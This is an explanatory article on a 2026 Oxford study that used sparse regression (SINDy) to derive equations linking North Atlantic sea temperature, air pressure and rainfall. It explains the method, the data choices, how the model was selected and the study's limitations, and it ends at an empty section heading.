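# The Oxford equation-discovery study of North Atlantic climate

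## What did the Oxford team announce, and what problem were they working on?

The climate of the North Atlantic varies over decades as well as from year to year. The sea surface can be warm for one generation and cool for the next, and northern Europe can have years of wet winters followed by years of dry ones. Climate scientists have known about these swings for decades, but they still disagree about how the ocean and the atmosphere affect each other and about the role of rainfall.

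In 2026 a team led from the University of Oxford used a computer to extract equations for decade-scale swings in North Atlantic climate from weather records. Nicoll, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *New insights into decadal climate variability in the North Atlantic*, found three linked equations, with 26 terms in total, for the rates of change of sea temperature, air pressure and rainfall. When run forward in time, the equations produced irregular swings with a marked cycle of about 20 years, which also appears in the records. Because terms containing rainfall appeared in almost every version of the equations that the computer tried, the team proposes that rainfall links the ocean to the atmosphere. The equations also showed some skill at forecasting weather records from before 1940.

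Andrew Nicoll, a doctoral student in Oxford's Department of Physics, wrote the software and ran the analysis. He conceived the study with Hannah Christensen, a professor of atmospheric physics in the same department, and Chris Huntingford of the UK Centre for Ecology and Hydrology. Doug Smith of the Hadley Centre, the climate research arm of the Met Office (Britain's national weather service), helped them interpret the results.

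The team submitted the manuscript to the journal *Earth System Dynamics* on 15 December 2025, and the journal opened the preprint for public discussion on 30 December. Nicoll and colleagues presented the work at a geosciences conference in Vienna on 5 May 2026. They revised the manuscript later that month, and the journal accepted it on 26 July and published it on 7 August. The university announced the work on 7 October in a news item by MacLeod (2026), *Using AI-Discovered Equations to Study Climate Variability*.

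The journal's editors made it a highlight paper, one of 17 that Earth System Dynamics (2026) listed for the year up to early October, because it "exemplifies how machine-learning methods do not only work as black boxes". A black box is a program that makes predictions without revealing how it reached them. The editors praised the method and did not mention rainfall or the 20-year cycle. The journal had also highlighted a March 2025 article in which Huntingford, Nicoll and two colleagues recommended equation discovery to climate scientists, so the 2026 paper is partly an attempt to act on that recommendation.

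The announcement is bolder than the paper in places. Christensen told MacLeod that "our ML [machine learning] tools are now revealing new scientific knowledge". But Nicoll and colleagues write in the paper that the equations "do not in themselves distinguish cause and effect", and that their proposed mechanisms are consistent with existing theory, though the equations do not prove them. For now, the findings are probably better described as new hypotheses. Christensen also said the team would spend the coming months checking the new ideas against observations.

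### The AMV, the NAO and the AMOC

The Atlantic Multidecadal Variability (AMV) is a slow alternation between warm and cool surface water across the whole North Atlantic. Many researchers still use an older name, the Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation. *A Delay Equation Model for the Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation* (2020) puts the length of its dominant cycle at fifty to seventy years.

Warm phases of the AMV tend to bring more Atlantic hurricanes. They also pull the tropical rain belt north towards the Sahel, the dry strip of Africa along the southern edge of the Sahara. In cool phases the belt sits further south and the Sahel is more prone to drought. Researchers have tied the AMV to summer weather in Europe and North America. *North Atlantic Sea Surface Temperature Variability*, a review of the field (He, Patrizio and colleagues, 2026), adds links to heat waves and wildfire risk. Other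 influences complicate all these links. El Niño and a slow cycle in the Pacific also affect Sahel rainfall and hurricanes, so a drought in a cool phase of the AMV may be due in large part to conditions in the Pacific.

The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a see-saw in air pressure. Pressure is usually high around the Azores and low around Iceland, and the contrast drives westerly winds across the ocean towards Europe. When the contrast is larger than usual, the NAO is positive. Storms then take a more northerly track, and northern Europe has a wet winter while southern Europe has a dry one. A negative NAO tends to have the opposite effects. The NAO "dominates winters in Western Europe and eastern North America", according to *Mitigation needed to avoid unprecedented multi-decadal North Atlantic Oscillation magnitude* (Smith, Hermanson and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the same Doug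 Smith.

Unlike the AMV, the NAO can flip within weeks. Many researchers used to treat it as white noise, meaning that its past values don't help predict its future ones. But it also drifts over decades, and forecasters have found they can predict some of this drift by averaging many runs of a climate model.

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is the system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Surface water sinks in the far north, in places such as the Labrador Sea between Canada and Greenland, where it loses heat to the air and becomes dense. A stronger AMOC brings more heat north. According to He and colleagues, the AMOC is a main driver of the AMV in long climate simulations. The Oxford equations have no variable for the AMOC, and the team refers to it only when explaining what the terms might mean physically.

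### Three numbers a month

To write equations for these patterns, the team had to reduce each one to one number per month, called an index. All three indices are calculated from anomalies, which are departures from the average for 1950 to 2022.

Nicoll and colleagues calculated the AMV index by averaging the sea surface temperature anomaly over the Atlantic from the equator to 60°N, between 80°W and the Greenwich meridian. They then subtracted the average anomaly for the globe between 60°S and 60°N. This removes most of the warming the Atlantic shares with the rest of the world, so the index measures how warm the Atlantic is by comparison.

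The NAO index is the sea-level pressure anomaly in a small box around the Azores minus that in another small box around Iceland. For the rainfall index, the team averaged the total precipitation anomaly over a much larger box, from 15°N to 75°N and from 60°W to the Greenwich meridian. That box runs from the latitude of Senegal to well inside the Arctic. A single average over such an area doesn't show where the rain fell, so a wet month off Greenland and a wet month off Portugal can produce the same value.

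Finally, the team divided each index by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread. This removes the units (degrees, pascals and metres of rain), so a value of +1 in any of the three series means one standard deviation above average. Readers can then directly compare the sizes of the terms in the equations.

The team took its monthly data on North Atlantic sea temperature, pressure and rain since 1950 from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather, because nobody had measured all of these everywhere in every month. To make a reanalysis, a weather centre runs a modern forecasting model over past decades and keeps correcting it with observations made at the time from ships, weather stations, balloons and, in later years, satellites. The model's physics fills the gaps between measurements to give a complete map for every date.

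The team mainly used ERA5, a dataset from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for January 1950 to December 2022. It kept back the years 1900 to 1949 to check the equations, and for those years it used ERA20C, an older product from the same centre that includes only surface observations.

The team treated ERA5 as the truth, which is reasonable for pressure and sea temperature but less so for rainfall. ERA5 includes no rainfall measurements from before 2010, so its earlier rainfall figures are what its model calculated from other weather data. MacLeod's phrase "monthly observed records" therefore overstates how much of the rainfall data was observed. Nicoll and colleagues compared ERA5's rainfall with a separate record that combines rain gauges and satellites, and found a correlation of 0.4 over the North Atlantic for 1982 to 2020, where 1 would be perfect agreement and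 0 none. That is low, given that the paper's most novel claim depends on rainfall. The team used ERA5 anyway because the satellite-and-gauge record begins only in 1979, and they wanted a consistent series long enough to contain decadal changes.

### Why decades are hard to study

The team had 876 months of ERA5 data, which covers little more than one example of a swing that takes fifty to seventy years. The AMV index on its own goes back about 160 years, enough for two or three. A 20-year cycle has repeated between three and four times since 1950, which is still few from which to infer a rule. Continuous monitoring of the AMOC began only in 2004 at 26.5°N and in 2014 across the subpolar ocean.

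Researchers usually get around a short record by simulating a long one. A climate model can run for a thousand years with no change in greenhouse gases or volcanic activity, so they can study swings that arise purely within the system. But the models differ too much from the real Atlantic and from each other. He and colleagues report that the AMV is less persistent in current models than in observations, and that the timing between changes in the AMOC and changes in the AMV varies widely from model to model. *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply*, a study of retrospective forecasts covering six decades, concludes that models also underestimate the predictable part of the NAO by a factor of about ten. These failings are a good reason to go back to the records and see how much structure researchers can find in them directly.

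The ocean and atmosphere also influence each other. In a winter with a strongly positive NAO, stronger winds immediately cool the subpolar ocean. They also draw heat from the water in the areas where it sinks, which can strengthen the AMOC. Some years later, the stronger AMOC brings extra warmth to the region the winds had cooled. The changed pattern of sea temperature also affects the winds, although most studies find that this effect is weak outside the tropics.

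The temperature and pressure records show all of these effects combined. A correlation between the AMV and the NAO could mean that the air drives the sea, that the sea drives the air, or that something else, such as pollution or volcanic dust, drives the sea while the NAO varies independently. Specialists still disagree about how much of the AMV comes from ocean currents, random weather and outside influences.

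### What the team asked

Nicoll and colleagues wanted to know how the AMV and the NAO influence each other over decades, and whether rainfall connects them.

Rainfall could physically affect North Atlantic climate through both the atmosphere and the ocean. When water vapour condenses into rain, it releases heat, which warms the air and can alter the pressure pattern below, affecting the NAO. Fresh water is also lighter than salt water, so extra rain over the Labrador Sea could make the surface water too light to sink. This would slow the AMOC and reduce the heat it carries north. A warmer sea tends to produce more rain, so rainfall and the ocean form a feedback loop.

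Earlier researchers had found evidence for several of these links individually, but the field lacked an account of how all three quantities affect one another. The rainfall index is a fairly crude measure because it represents both the heat released in the air and the fresh water entering the sea. If rainfall matters in the equations, the equations alone cannot show which of the two is responsible. The team acknowledges this and suggests that later work could include heat and freshwater flows as separate variables.

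The team also wanted equations that a person could read. Existing decadal forecasts come from full climate models, which calculate the state of the air and ocean at a huge number of points on a three-dimensional grid. Nicoll and colleagues instead described the whole basin with three numbers. They reasoned that if such a small system can reproduce the main behaviour of the large one, it should also have some predictive power, and a scientist can inspect each of its terms and ask what process it might represent.

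"We let the data guide us towards the equations", Nicoll told MacLeod. The researchers limited this guidance by choosing the three quantities and the kinds of term that the equations could contain. Within those limits, an algorithm called SINDy, a form of regression that keeps a few terms from a long list, selected which influences to keep and set their strengths.

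## How does a computer find equations in data?

SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) produces differential equations, which give the rate at which something is changing based on its present state. Anyone with such an equation and a starting value can calculate the value a moment later, use that to calculate the next, and so on.

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced SINDy in *Discovering governing equations from data* and compared their aim with Newton's advance on Kepler. Kepler fitted ellipses to records of the planets' positions. The ellipses described the orbits well, but they could not be used to predict what a planet would do if something disturbed it. Newton's rule for how motion changes also covers that case, and SINDy is an attempt to find rules of that kind directly from measurements.

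### From measurements to an equation

The computer starts with a table of measurements, with a row for each time and a column for each variable. In the Oxford study, each row is a month and the columns are the AMV, the NAO and rainfall. The computer then estimates how fast each variable was changing at each time. Instruments rarely record these rates, so the computer usually calculates them from the differences between neighbouring measurements.

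Next, the researcher writes a list of candidate terms, called a library. For two variables, x and y, the library might contain a constant, x, y, x², y² and xy. The product xy is a cross term, which allows the effect of one variable to depend on the other. The computer then calculates the value of every candidate at each time in the data.

The computer then runs a regression, which finds a multiplier, or coefficient, for each candidate so that the total comes as close as possible to the measured rates. The equation may contain squares and products, but only the coefficients are unknown, so this is the same linear regression that a spreadsheet performs, and it is fast.

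An ordinary regression gives almost every candidate some weight, however small. The last step is to remove the terms that contribute little, leaving a "sparse" equation. Brunton and colleagues justified this by arguing that only a few terms govern most physical systems. Their standard example is a model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. It has three variables and behaves chaotically, yet its equations contain only seven terms. The argument is less obviously right for three averages over an ocean basin, because each average combines many processes.

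### A worked example

Suppose that someone measures a quantity x at regular intervals and gets 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.12. The changes between readings are −2, −1.6 and −1.28. With a constant, x and x² as the candidates, the computer has this table to work from:

| Change to next reading | Constant | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| −1.6 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| −1.28 | 1 | 6.4 | 40.96 |

The regression has to reproduce the first column by multiplying each of the others by a fixed number and adding the results. Multiplying the x column by −0.2 does so exactly, and no other combination does. The constant and x² therefore get coefficients of zero, and the equation is change per step = −0.2x, which means the quantity loses a fifth of its value at every step. The voltage of a discharging capacitor follows the same kind of law, and the tutorial *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear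 Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) uses it to introduce the method.

The change over a whole step only approximates the rate at one instant, because this quantity shrinks during the step. If it shrinks smoothly, its rate of change at any moment is −0.223 times its value. The approximation improves as the readings get closer together.

### Penalties and cut-offs

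There are two common ways to remove unimportant terms. Nicoll and colleagues used the LASSO, a statistical technique that charges the equation for the size of its coefficients. Brunton and colleagues, and later Huntingford, Nicoll and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for equation discovery with AI in the climate sciences*, write it like this:

$$\hat{\xi} = \underset{\xi}{\arg\min}\;\left( \lVert \Theta\xi - y \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert \xi \rVert_1 \right)$$

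- y is the list of measured rates for one variable (the first column in the example).
- Θ (theta) is the table of candidate values (the other three columns).
- ξ (xi) is a list of coefficients, one for each candidate, so Θξ is the list of rates that the equation would predict.
- ‖Θξ − y‖₂ is the misfit. To get it, the computer squares each error, adds up the squares and takes the square root.
- ‖ξ‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, ignoring minus signs.
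- λ (lambda) is a number that sets the price of each unit of coefficient.
- "arg min" means the choice of ξ that makes the total as small as possible. The hat on the left marks that choice.

When λ is zero, there is no penalty on the coefficients and the LASSO is an ordinary regression. As λ rises, a term has to reduce the misfit by more to outweigh its penalty, and any term that doesn't gets a coefficient of exactly zero. The remaining coefficients also shrink somewhat, because smaller coefficients incur a smaller penalty.

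Brunton and colleagues mostly used a simpler procedure, partly because the LASSO can be slow on very large datasets. Their program runs an ordinary regression, deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller than a cut-off, reruns the regression on the remaining terms, and repeats this until no more terms are deleted. They also call the cut-off λ, which can be confusing.

Nicoll and colleagues seem to mix the LASSO with a cut-off in their description. They name the LASSO but add that "coefficients are set to zero if their magnitude is less than λ", which is how the cut-off works. In the LASSO, λ sets the weight of the penalty on large coefficients, and its effect depends on the scale of the data. Most software squares the misfit before adding the penalty. In the worked example, with x as the only candidate, a λ of 20 in that version would shrink the coefficient from −0.2 to about −0.15, and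 x would disappear only when λ reached 82. With a cut-off, any λ above 0.2 would delete it. The team tried a range of values for λ, so the ambiguity is probably a bigger problem for anyone repeating the calculation than for the results.

### How noise lets false terms in

Real measurements contain errors, and calculating rates makes the errors worse. Suppose the third reading in the example was 6.5 instead of 6.4, an error of less than 2%. That reading ends one step and starts the next, so two of the changes become −1.5 and −1.38, which are wrong by about 6% and 8%. Li and colleagues show that rapid jitter causes the largest errors, because the error in the rate grows in proportion to the jitter's frequency. Researchers therefore often smooth their data first, as the Oxford team did by averaging over twelve months.

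An ordinary regression on the faulty readings gives the equation change = −3.39 + 0.62x − 0.05x². It matches all three changes perfectly, but it is wrong. The coefficient of x has the wrong sign, and two false terms compensate for it. If x were 2, the equation would predict a fall of 2.3, taking the quantity below zero, when the true fall is 0.4. Statisticians call this overfitting, which happens here because the equation has enough adjustable numbers to reproduce the errors along with the pattern.

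Repeated deletion can repair the damage, but only if the researcher picks a suitable cut-off:

| Cut-off | Resulting equation for the change |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.39 + 0.62x − 0.05x² |
| 0.10 | −0.15 − 0.18x |
| 0.15 | −0.199x |
| 0.20 | no terms left |

With a cut-off of 0.15, the program first deletes x², then deletes the constant, which has become small enough to remove, and ends up very close to the true law. Only a narrow range of cut-offs works, from about 0.148 to 0.181. The right answer is easy to recognize here because the law was known from the start. With real data, researchers usually try many values of λ and compare the resulting equations on measurements kept out of the fit. They look for the point beyond which extra terms add little accuracy.

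A term with a small coefficient can still have a large effect. In the faulty equation, x² has the smallest coefficient, but when x is 10 that term contributes almost −5 to the change. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that candidates whose sizes differ greatly be put on a common scale before the regression.

### Refitting to resampled data

A real relationship should show up in most of the data, whereas a false term often depends on a few unlucky readings. Bootstrapping uses this difference. The computer builds a new table by drawing rows at random from the original, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. If the new table is as long as the original, it will contain about 63% of the original rows on average. The computer fits an equation to the new table, then repeats the process hundreds of times.

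In *Ensemble-SINDy* (2021), Fasel, Kutz and colleagues combined this technique with SINDy. The final equation can use either the mean or the median of each coefficient across the refits. Suppose five refits give x the coefficients −0.19, −0.21, −0.20, −0.35 and −0.20, and give x² the coefficients 0, 0, 0.04, 0 and −0.03. The medians are −0.20 and 0, so x² drops out. The means are −0.23 and 0.002, so one bad refit distorts the coefficient of x, and x² stays in the equation even though its coefficient is zero in most of the refits. Nicoll and colleagues used the medians from a thousand refits.

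Fasel and colleagues also counted how often each term appeared across the refits, and in one test they discarded any term that appeared in fewer than 60 of 100. Resampling sometimes helped a great deal. On simulated data from a chemical reaction with 20% noise, an existing version of SINDy never found the right set of terms, while the version with resampling found it 99.5% of the time. They also tried the method on a real record of only 21 points, the number of lynx and hare pelts that the Hudson's Bay Company collected each year from 1900 to 1920. The method found the standard predator-prey equations, in which a cross term (lynx times hares) represents lynx preying on hares.

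In all these tests the researchers knew, or had good reason to expect, what the right equations were, but nobody has such equations to check the results against for the North Atlantic.

Resampling also can't correct an error that runs through the whole record. *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares* (2026), a paper on a rival technique, notes that the combined equation may keep the biases of the individual samples. If ERA5's early rainfall figures are consistently wrong, every resampled table will contain the same mistake. Neighbouring months are also very similar, especially after the team's twelve-month averaging, so a table that leaves out one month will usually include others nearly identical to it. The refits therefore probably agree more closely than equations from separate periods of Atlantic history would.

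### Searching over the form of the equation

SINDy can only choose from the terms on its list. Under Kepler's third law, the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to its distance from the Sun raised to the power of 1.5. If the list held only whole-number powers of distance, SINDy could approximate the law over a limited range but could not find the exact equation.

Symbolic regression in the wider sense also searches over the form of the expression. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes a program that does this by imitating evolution. By default, it starts with 40 populations of 1,000 short random expressions. It repeatedly picks a few, compares how well they fit the data, and copies a good one with a random alteration, such as changing a multiplication sign to a plus sign. Sometimes it swaps parts between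 two expressions. It also adjusts the numerical constants and favours short expressions over long ones that fit equally well.

The wider search can find forms that nobody thought to list, but it must examine far more possibilities. Brunton and colleagues developed SINDy partly because they found that such searches needed a lot of computation, were hard to scale up and were prone to overfitting. The terminology varies. Huntingford and colleagues count SINDy as a type of symbolic regression, while Cranmer presents it as an alternative to the evolutionary kind.

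Neural networks don't produce a readable formula. A network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers, often millions of them, until the outputs match the data. The network can be very accurate, but none of the numbers means anything by itself. Huntingford and colleagues distinguish between "explainable" AI, in which a researcher uses extra tools to justify a black box's predictions, and "interpretable" AI, whose output a person can read directly. They classify equation discovery as interpretable.

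*AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, describes a comparison of programs that learned to imitate the atmosphere from ERA5. The programs did well at the short forecasts they were designed for. But when researchers raised the ocean temperature everywhere by the same amount, the programs' responses varied widely and were mostly unreliable. Gavin attributes this to the programs learning correlations, which they treat as permanent, instead of physics.

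SINDy learns from correlations too. Li and colleagues say that its equations tend to generalize better to new conditions than neural networks do, but Huntingford and colleagues caution that equation discovery does not guarantee this. The advantage of an equation is that a climate scientist can look at a term, ask what process could be responsible for it, and reject the term if none could.

### Where the method came from

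Researchers were regressing rates of change on a list of candidate terms before SINDy. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) credits Yao and Bollt with a very similar formulation. They did nothing to encourage sparsity, so their equations generally kept every term on the list. Brunton and colleagues, whose journal paper appeared in 2016, added the pruning.

They tested their method on simulated data from Lorenz's convection model, letting the program choose from every combination of the three variables up to the fifth power. It picked the right terms and got their coefficients to within 0.03% of the true values. The program had 100,000 closely spaced readings to work with, far more data than the Oxford team's 876 months.

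Another test used a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, for which specialists had taken about 30 years to work out a simple set of equations. SINDy found similar equations, with squares and products but no cubes. When Brunton and colleagues left out the data from before the flow settled into its regular rhythm, SINDy produced equations with cubes instead. A record that covers only part of a system's behaviour can therefore lead to an equation that fits well but has the wrong form.

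Kravtsov, Kondrashov and Ghil fitted equations to climate data in *Multilevel Regression Modeling of Nonlinear Processes* (2005), a decade before SINDy existed. An anonymous referee described the Oxford study by Nicoll and colleagues as "quadratic regression in the spirit of Kravtsov et al. (2005)". For a system of three variables, both studies gave each equation the same ten terms: a constant, the three variables, their squares and their cross terms.

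Kravtsov and colleagues also practised on Lorenz's model. With frequent readings over a long period, they estimated one coefficient at 10.02 when its true value was 10. When the readings were 16 times further apart, the estimate fell to 9.36. On a very short record with widely spaced readings, a coefficient that should have been 2.67 came out as 1.27, with a standard error of 4.08, so the data barely constrained it. Some candidates rose and fell so nearly together that the regression couldn't separate their effects, a problem called collinearity. When they removed the constant from the equations, the estimate improved to 2.96, with a standard error of 0.45. Pruning can thus make the remaining coefficients more reliable as well as shorten the equation.

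The two approaches differ in how they treat collinearity and noise. Kravtsov and colleagues merged overlapping candidates into combinations and did not use a sparsity penalty. They also modelled the unexplained part of each rate as a series of random pushes. The Oxford equations have no random part, so the starting values determine everything that follows. The referee thought this was the main departure from earlier work and was surprised that such a small system could produce realistic variations without random pushes. In the referee's experience, the unexplained part is usually large, although the twelve-month averaging may have reduced it.

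Pruning mattered less in the Oxford study than the name SINDy suggests. The three equations have ten candidate terms each, and the team's chosen model keeps 26 of the 30. That model is close to what Kravtsov and colleagues would have got from their list without pruning, so the referee's description is fair.

### In what sense is this AI?

MacLeod calls equation discovery "an emerging AI approach", and the paper calls it "AI-based". The method here is sparse regression, with no neural network or language model. Huntingford and colleagues say they use "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably. SINDy is machine learning in the sense that a program uses data to select terms and set their coefficients. By that standard, much of ordinary statistics is also AI, though Kravtsov and colleagues simply called their own work regression.

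A better argument for the label is historical. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces equation discovery back to BACON, an early AI program that Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues built to rediscover known scientific laws. BACON looked for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant, such as the ratio of −0.2 between the change and the value in the worked example. Equation discovery has been part of AI research for decades, so "emerging" is also a questionable description, except perhaps within climate science.

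King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise them. SINDy does none of this, and in the Oxford study the researchers proposed the physical mechanisms themselves.

Some newer equation-finding systems use language models. *SymbolicLM* (2026) assembled more than 160,000 equations to train and test language models that turn data into formulas. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), a language model proposes the candidate terms, whereas Nicoll and colleagues chose theirs by hand.

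## How did the team get from 73 years of records to one set of equations?

Nicoll and colleagues used a program to fit 800 sets of equations to the North Atlantic records. After they removed duplicates and empty results, 344 sets remained, ranging from a single term to all 30. The researchers themselves decided which to keep, and the final equations are so long because of the rule they used.

### Dividing up the years

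The team gave each part of the record a different job:

| Years | Dataset | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2022 | ERA5 | Fitting the equations (training) |
| 1940–1949 | ERA20C | Comparing the candidates (validation) |
| 1900–1939 | ERA20C | Testing the chosen model |

To guard against overfitting, the team compared its candidates on a different decade. With 344 candidates, one might still do well on that decade by luck, so the forty years before 1940 provide a further check.

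Forecasters more often fit a model to early years and test it on later ones. The team worked backwards because ERA5 is the more accurate dataset and they wanted the best data for the fitting. Switching datasets adds some risk, but the two agree fairly well even on rainfall, with a correlation of 0.89 between their monthly figures for 1950 to 2010. (The paper refers at one point to "the ERA5 validation set", which seems to be a slip.)

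The validation period is short because the team wanted to save most of the early years for testing. Ten years is half of a 20-year cycle, so the candidates could fit those years well without reproducing the cycle correctly.

### Smoothing the data

The training data consist of 876 monthly values for each of the three indices. Before fitting equations, the team replaced these values with twelve-month running averages. They were interested in changes over decades, and averaging removes much of the faster variation. They also found that averaging made the equations more stable.

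Averaging makes the rates of change that SINDy fits much smaller than the raw monthly jumps, but the weather of individual months still affects them. Neighbouring averages share eleven of their twelve months, so the difference between them depends only on the month that enters and the month that leaves. Moving the window forward a month from January–December 1950 adds January 1951 and drops January 1950. If the NAO index was 0.3 in January 1950 and 1.5 in January 1951, the average rises by a twelfth of the difference, or 0.1.

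### Eight hundred fits

The library had ten candidate terms per equation, or 30 in all, built from A (the AMV), N (the NAO) and P (rainfall). The team stopped at squares and cross terms because the record is short and a longer list would have increased the risk of overfitting. Adding every cubic term would have doubled the list to 60.

The team then varied two settings: λ, which controls how readily the program drops terms, and the amount of data in each fit. λ ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005, which the paper counts as 200 values. Three of the four data options used random samples equal to 25%, 50% or 75% of the data. For each of these sizes, the program fitted equations to a thousand samples and took the median of each coefficient. For the fourth option, it fitted the whole record once. Four options and 200 values of λ give 800 models, which required about 600,000 fits.

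The program took each median separately, so a combined model may not match any of the thousand fits it was built from. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the combined equations will give plausible results in simulations spanning centuries.

The paper leaves it unclear whether λ was a penalty or a cut-off. The largest coefficient in the ten-term model is about 0.02 per month. If the program had deleted every monthly coefficient smaller than λ, almost no terms would have remained beyond the fourth value of λ, and the team would have ended up with about 16 models instead of 344. So either λ worked as a penalty or the program measured time in longer units. Anyone can check this in the code, which Nicoll and colleagues have published on Zenodo, a public research archive.

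The 344 models are also less varied than they might seem. Many contain the same terms and differ only slightly in their coefficients. All of them come from the same 73 years of records, so a term that appears in 300 models does not have 300 independent pieces of evidence behind it.

### Weighing error against length

To compare the models, the team used each one to predict the rates of change in the validation decade. They calculated the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and actual rates. This measures how well a model predicts the next small change from the present state. It doesn't involve running the model forward, so a model can score well and still drift to unrealistic values after fifty years.

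Longer models generally had smaller errors, so the team drew a curve called a Pareto front, which shows the best compromises between accuracy and length. A model is on the front if no other model is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Suppose a ten-term model has an error of 0.40, a 12-term model 0.45 and a 16-term model 0.38. The 12-term model is off the front because the ten-term model is both shorter and more accurate. The other two are on it, and choosing between them means deciding whether reducing the error by 0.02 is worth six extra terms.

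The errors began to level off at about ten terms. Researchers often choose a model near this bend, or "knee", and Nicoll and colleagues say they could have picked a ten-term model as their best for that reason. They also repeated the comparison using other parts of 1900–1949 for validation. The front barely changed, although this check meant looking at some of the years they had set aside for testing.

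### The ten-term model comes to a standstill

This is the ten-term model with the lowest error:

$$\tau \frac{dA}{dt} = -1.61N - 1.63NP$$

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = 1.21A - 0.66A^2 + 2.39AP + 1.58NP$$

$$\tau \frac{dP}{dt} = 0.95A^2 - 0.62N^2 - 1.37AP - 1.41NP$$

The left-hand side of each equation is a rate of change. The symbol τ (tau) stands for 120 months, so the numbers on the right are changes per decade. For example, when the NAO index is +1 and rainfall is average (P = 0), the AMV index falls by 1.61 per decade, or about 0.013 a month.

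The team ran these equations forward one month at a time from various starting values. Every run eventually reached a fixed point, a state in which the model stops changing for good. The real North Atlantic has kept varying for as long as anyone has measured it, so the team rejected the model as unrealistic.

A reader can find some of the resting states without a computer, because each of the ten terms contains A or N. If both are zero, all three right-hand sides are zero, whatever the value of P. According to these equations, if sea temperature and air pressure were exactly average and rainfall were two standard deviations above average, the North Atlantic would stay unusually wet forever.

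The model therefore has a line of fixed points, one for each value of P. Nicoll and colleagues instead report that all solutions end at one of five stable fixed points, but this disagrees with the coefficients they print. One of the five (A = 0, N = 0, P = −0.99) is on the line. The other four are also fixed points, but they are unstable, so a slight disturbance grows. For example, a small cloud of starting points around the one at A = −1.20, N = 0, P = −0.84 would initially grow in volume by more than a third per decade, whereas a cloud around a stable fixed point would shrink.

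The stable resting places are on parts of the line. When A and N are close to zero, a small disturbance dies away if P is between about −0.51 and 0, or below about −0.99, and grows elsewhere on the line. The objection to the ten-term model holds despite the mistake, because the model can still come to rest and stay there, but it has a continuous range of resting places instead of five.

### The 16-term model repeats itself

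The team next considered a 16-term model, which is also on the Pareto front:

$$\tau \frac{dA}{dt} = -1.69N + 0.52A^2 + 0.59P^2 - 1.53AP - 1.93NP$$

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = -0.90 + 1.33A - 0.65A^2 + 0.71P^2 - 0.81AN + 1.94AP + 1.64NP$$

$$\tau \frac{dP}{dt} = 0.82A^2 - 0.74N^2 - 1.35AP - 1.43NP$$

The rainfall equation has the same four terms as before, with slightly different coefficients. The six added terms are all in the other two equations, and they remove the line of fixed points. When A and N are zero, the AMV equation still contains 0.59P², which is zero only if P is zero. If P is also zero, the NAO equation still contains −0.90, so the NAO index starts to fall and the system does not stay at that point.

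This model keeps oscillating and ends up on a limit cycle, a closed loop that it follows again and again. The three indices rise and fall together in a pattern that includes swings of several lengths. The pattern repeats exactly, whereas the real North Atlantic is much less regular.

The team used power spectra to compare the models with the records. A power spectrum shows how much of a record's variation occurs at each cycle length, so a strong 20-year cycle appears as a peak at 20 years. Irregular records have broad spectra, with some variation at nearly every cycle length. The 16-term model's spectrum has narrow spikes with almost nothing between them.

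Those spikes are close to the spectral peaks of the 26-term model the team eventually chose, so the 16-term model already had roughly the right cycle lengths. The ten additional terms mainly made the motion irregular.

### Why the team chose 26 terms

Nicoll and colleagues added a second requirement, that a model must also vary realistically over long periods. To check this, they ran models for 50,000 simulated years and inspected the spectra. The results depended on the number of terms:

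| Number of terms | Long-run behaviour | Realistic spectrum? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | Stops, repeats a loop, or grows without limit | No |
| 14 to 20 | Stops or repeats a loop | No |
| 21 to 30 | Varies irregularly within limits | Yes |

The models with 21 or more terms have a chaotic attractor. Their values stay within bounds but never settle into a repeating pattern, and two runs that start almost identically eventually diverge.

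The team then chose the longest model on the Pareto front, which has 26 terms. It must have the lowest error of all 344 models, because a longer model with a smaller error would have extended the front. The team preferred this smaller error to a shorter set of equations, although a 21-term model would also have met the requirement and they report that the spectra of the models with more than 20 terms do not differ significantly.

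The team's reason for rejecting the short models is open to challenge because it ran every model without random disturbances, whereas weather constantly disturbs the real ocean. A system that would come to rest by itself can keep varying irregularly if something keeps pushing it, just as a swing keeps moving in a gusty wind. Climate scientists already use this idea in the standard linear inverse model (LIM), which combines linear equations with random noise. Without the noise, a typical LIM also comes to rest, so it would fail the Oxford team's test.

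Stéphane Vannitsem, who refereed the paper by Nicoll and colleagues, asked how much of the observed variation the equations account for, since the remainder would indicate how much noise to add. He thought the answer could also help the team select the best model. The team agrees in the published paper but leaves experiments with added noise to later work. Testing whether the ten-term or 16-term model would produce a realistic spectrum with noise seems like an obvious next step, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

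The team left the noise out because they wanted to know whether interactions between the three variables could sustain irregular swings by themselves. They found equations in which they do, but this doesn't show that the real Atlantic works that way, or that each of the extra terms represents a physical process. The 21-term threshold for chaos applies only to the models that this procedure produced from these data, since Lorenz's convection model is chaotic with only seven terms.

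The anonymous referee described the procedure as "a slew of model selection criteria". The team rejected models whose spectra looked unrealistic, so the chosen model's broad spectrum is not independent evidence in its favour. The 20-year peak is better evidence, because the rule, as the paper describes it, did not require a peak at any particular period. However, the paper gives no numerical standard for a realistic spectrum, and another group might judge the same spectra differently.

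### Are the equations simple or sparse?

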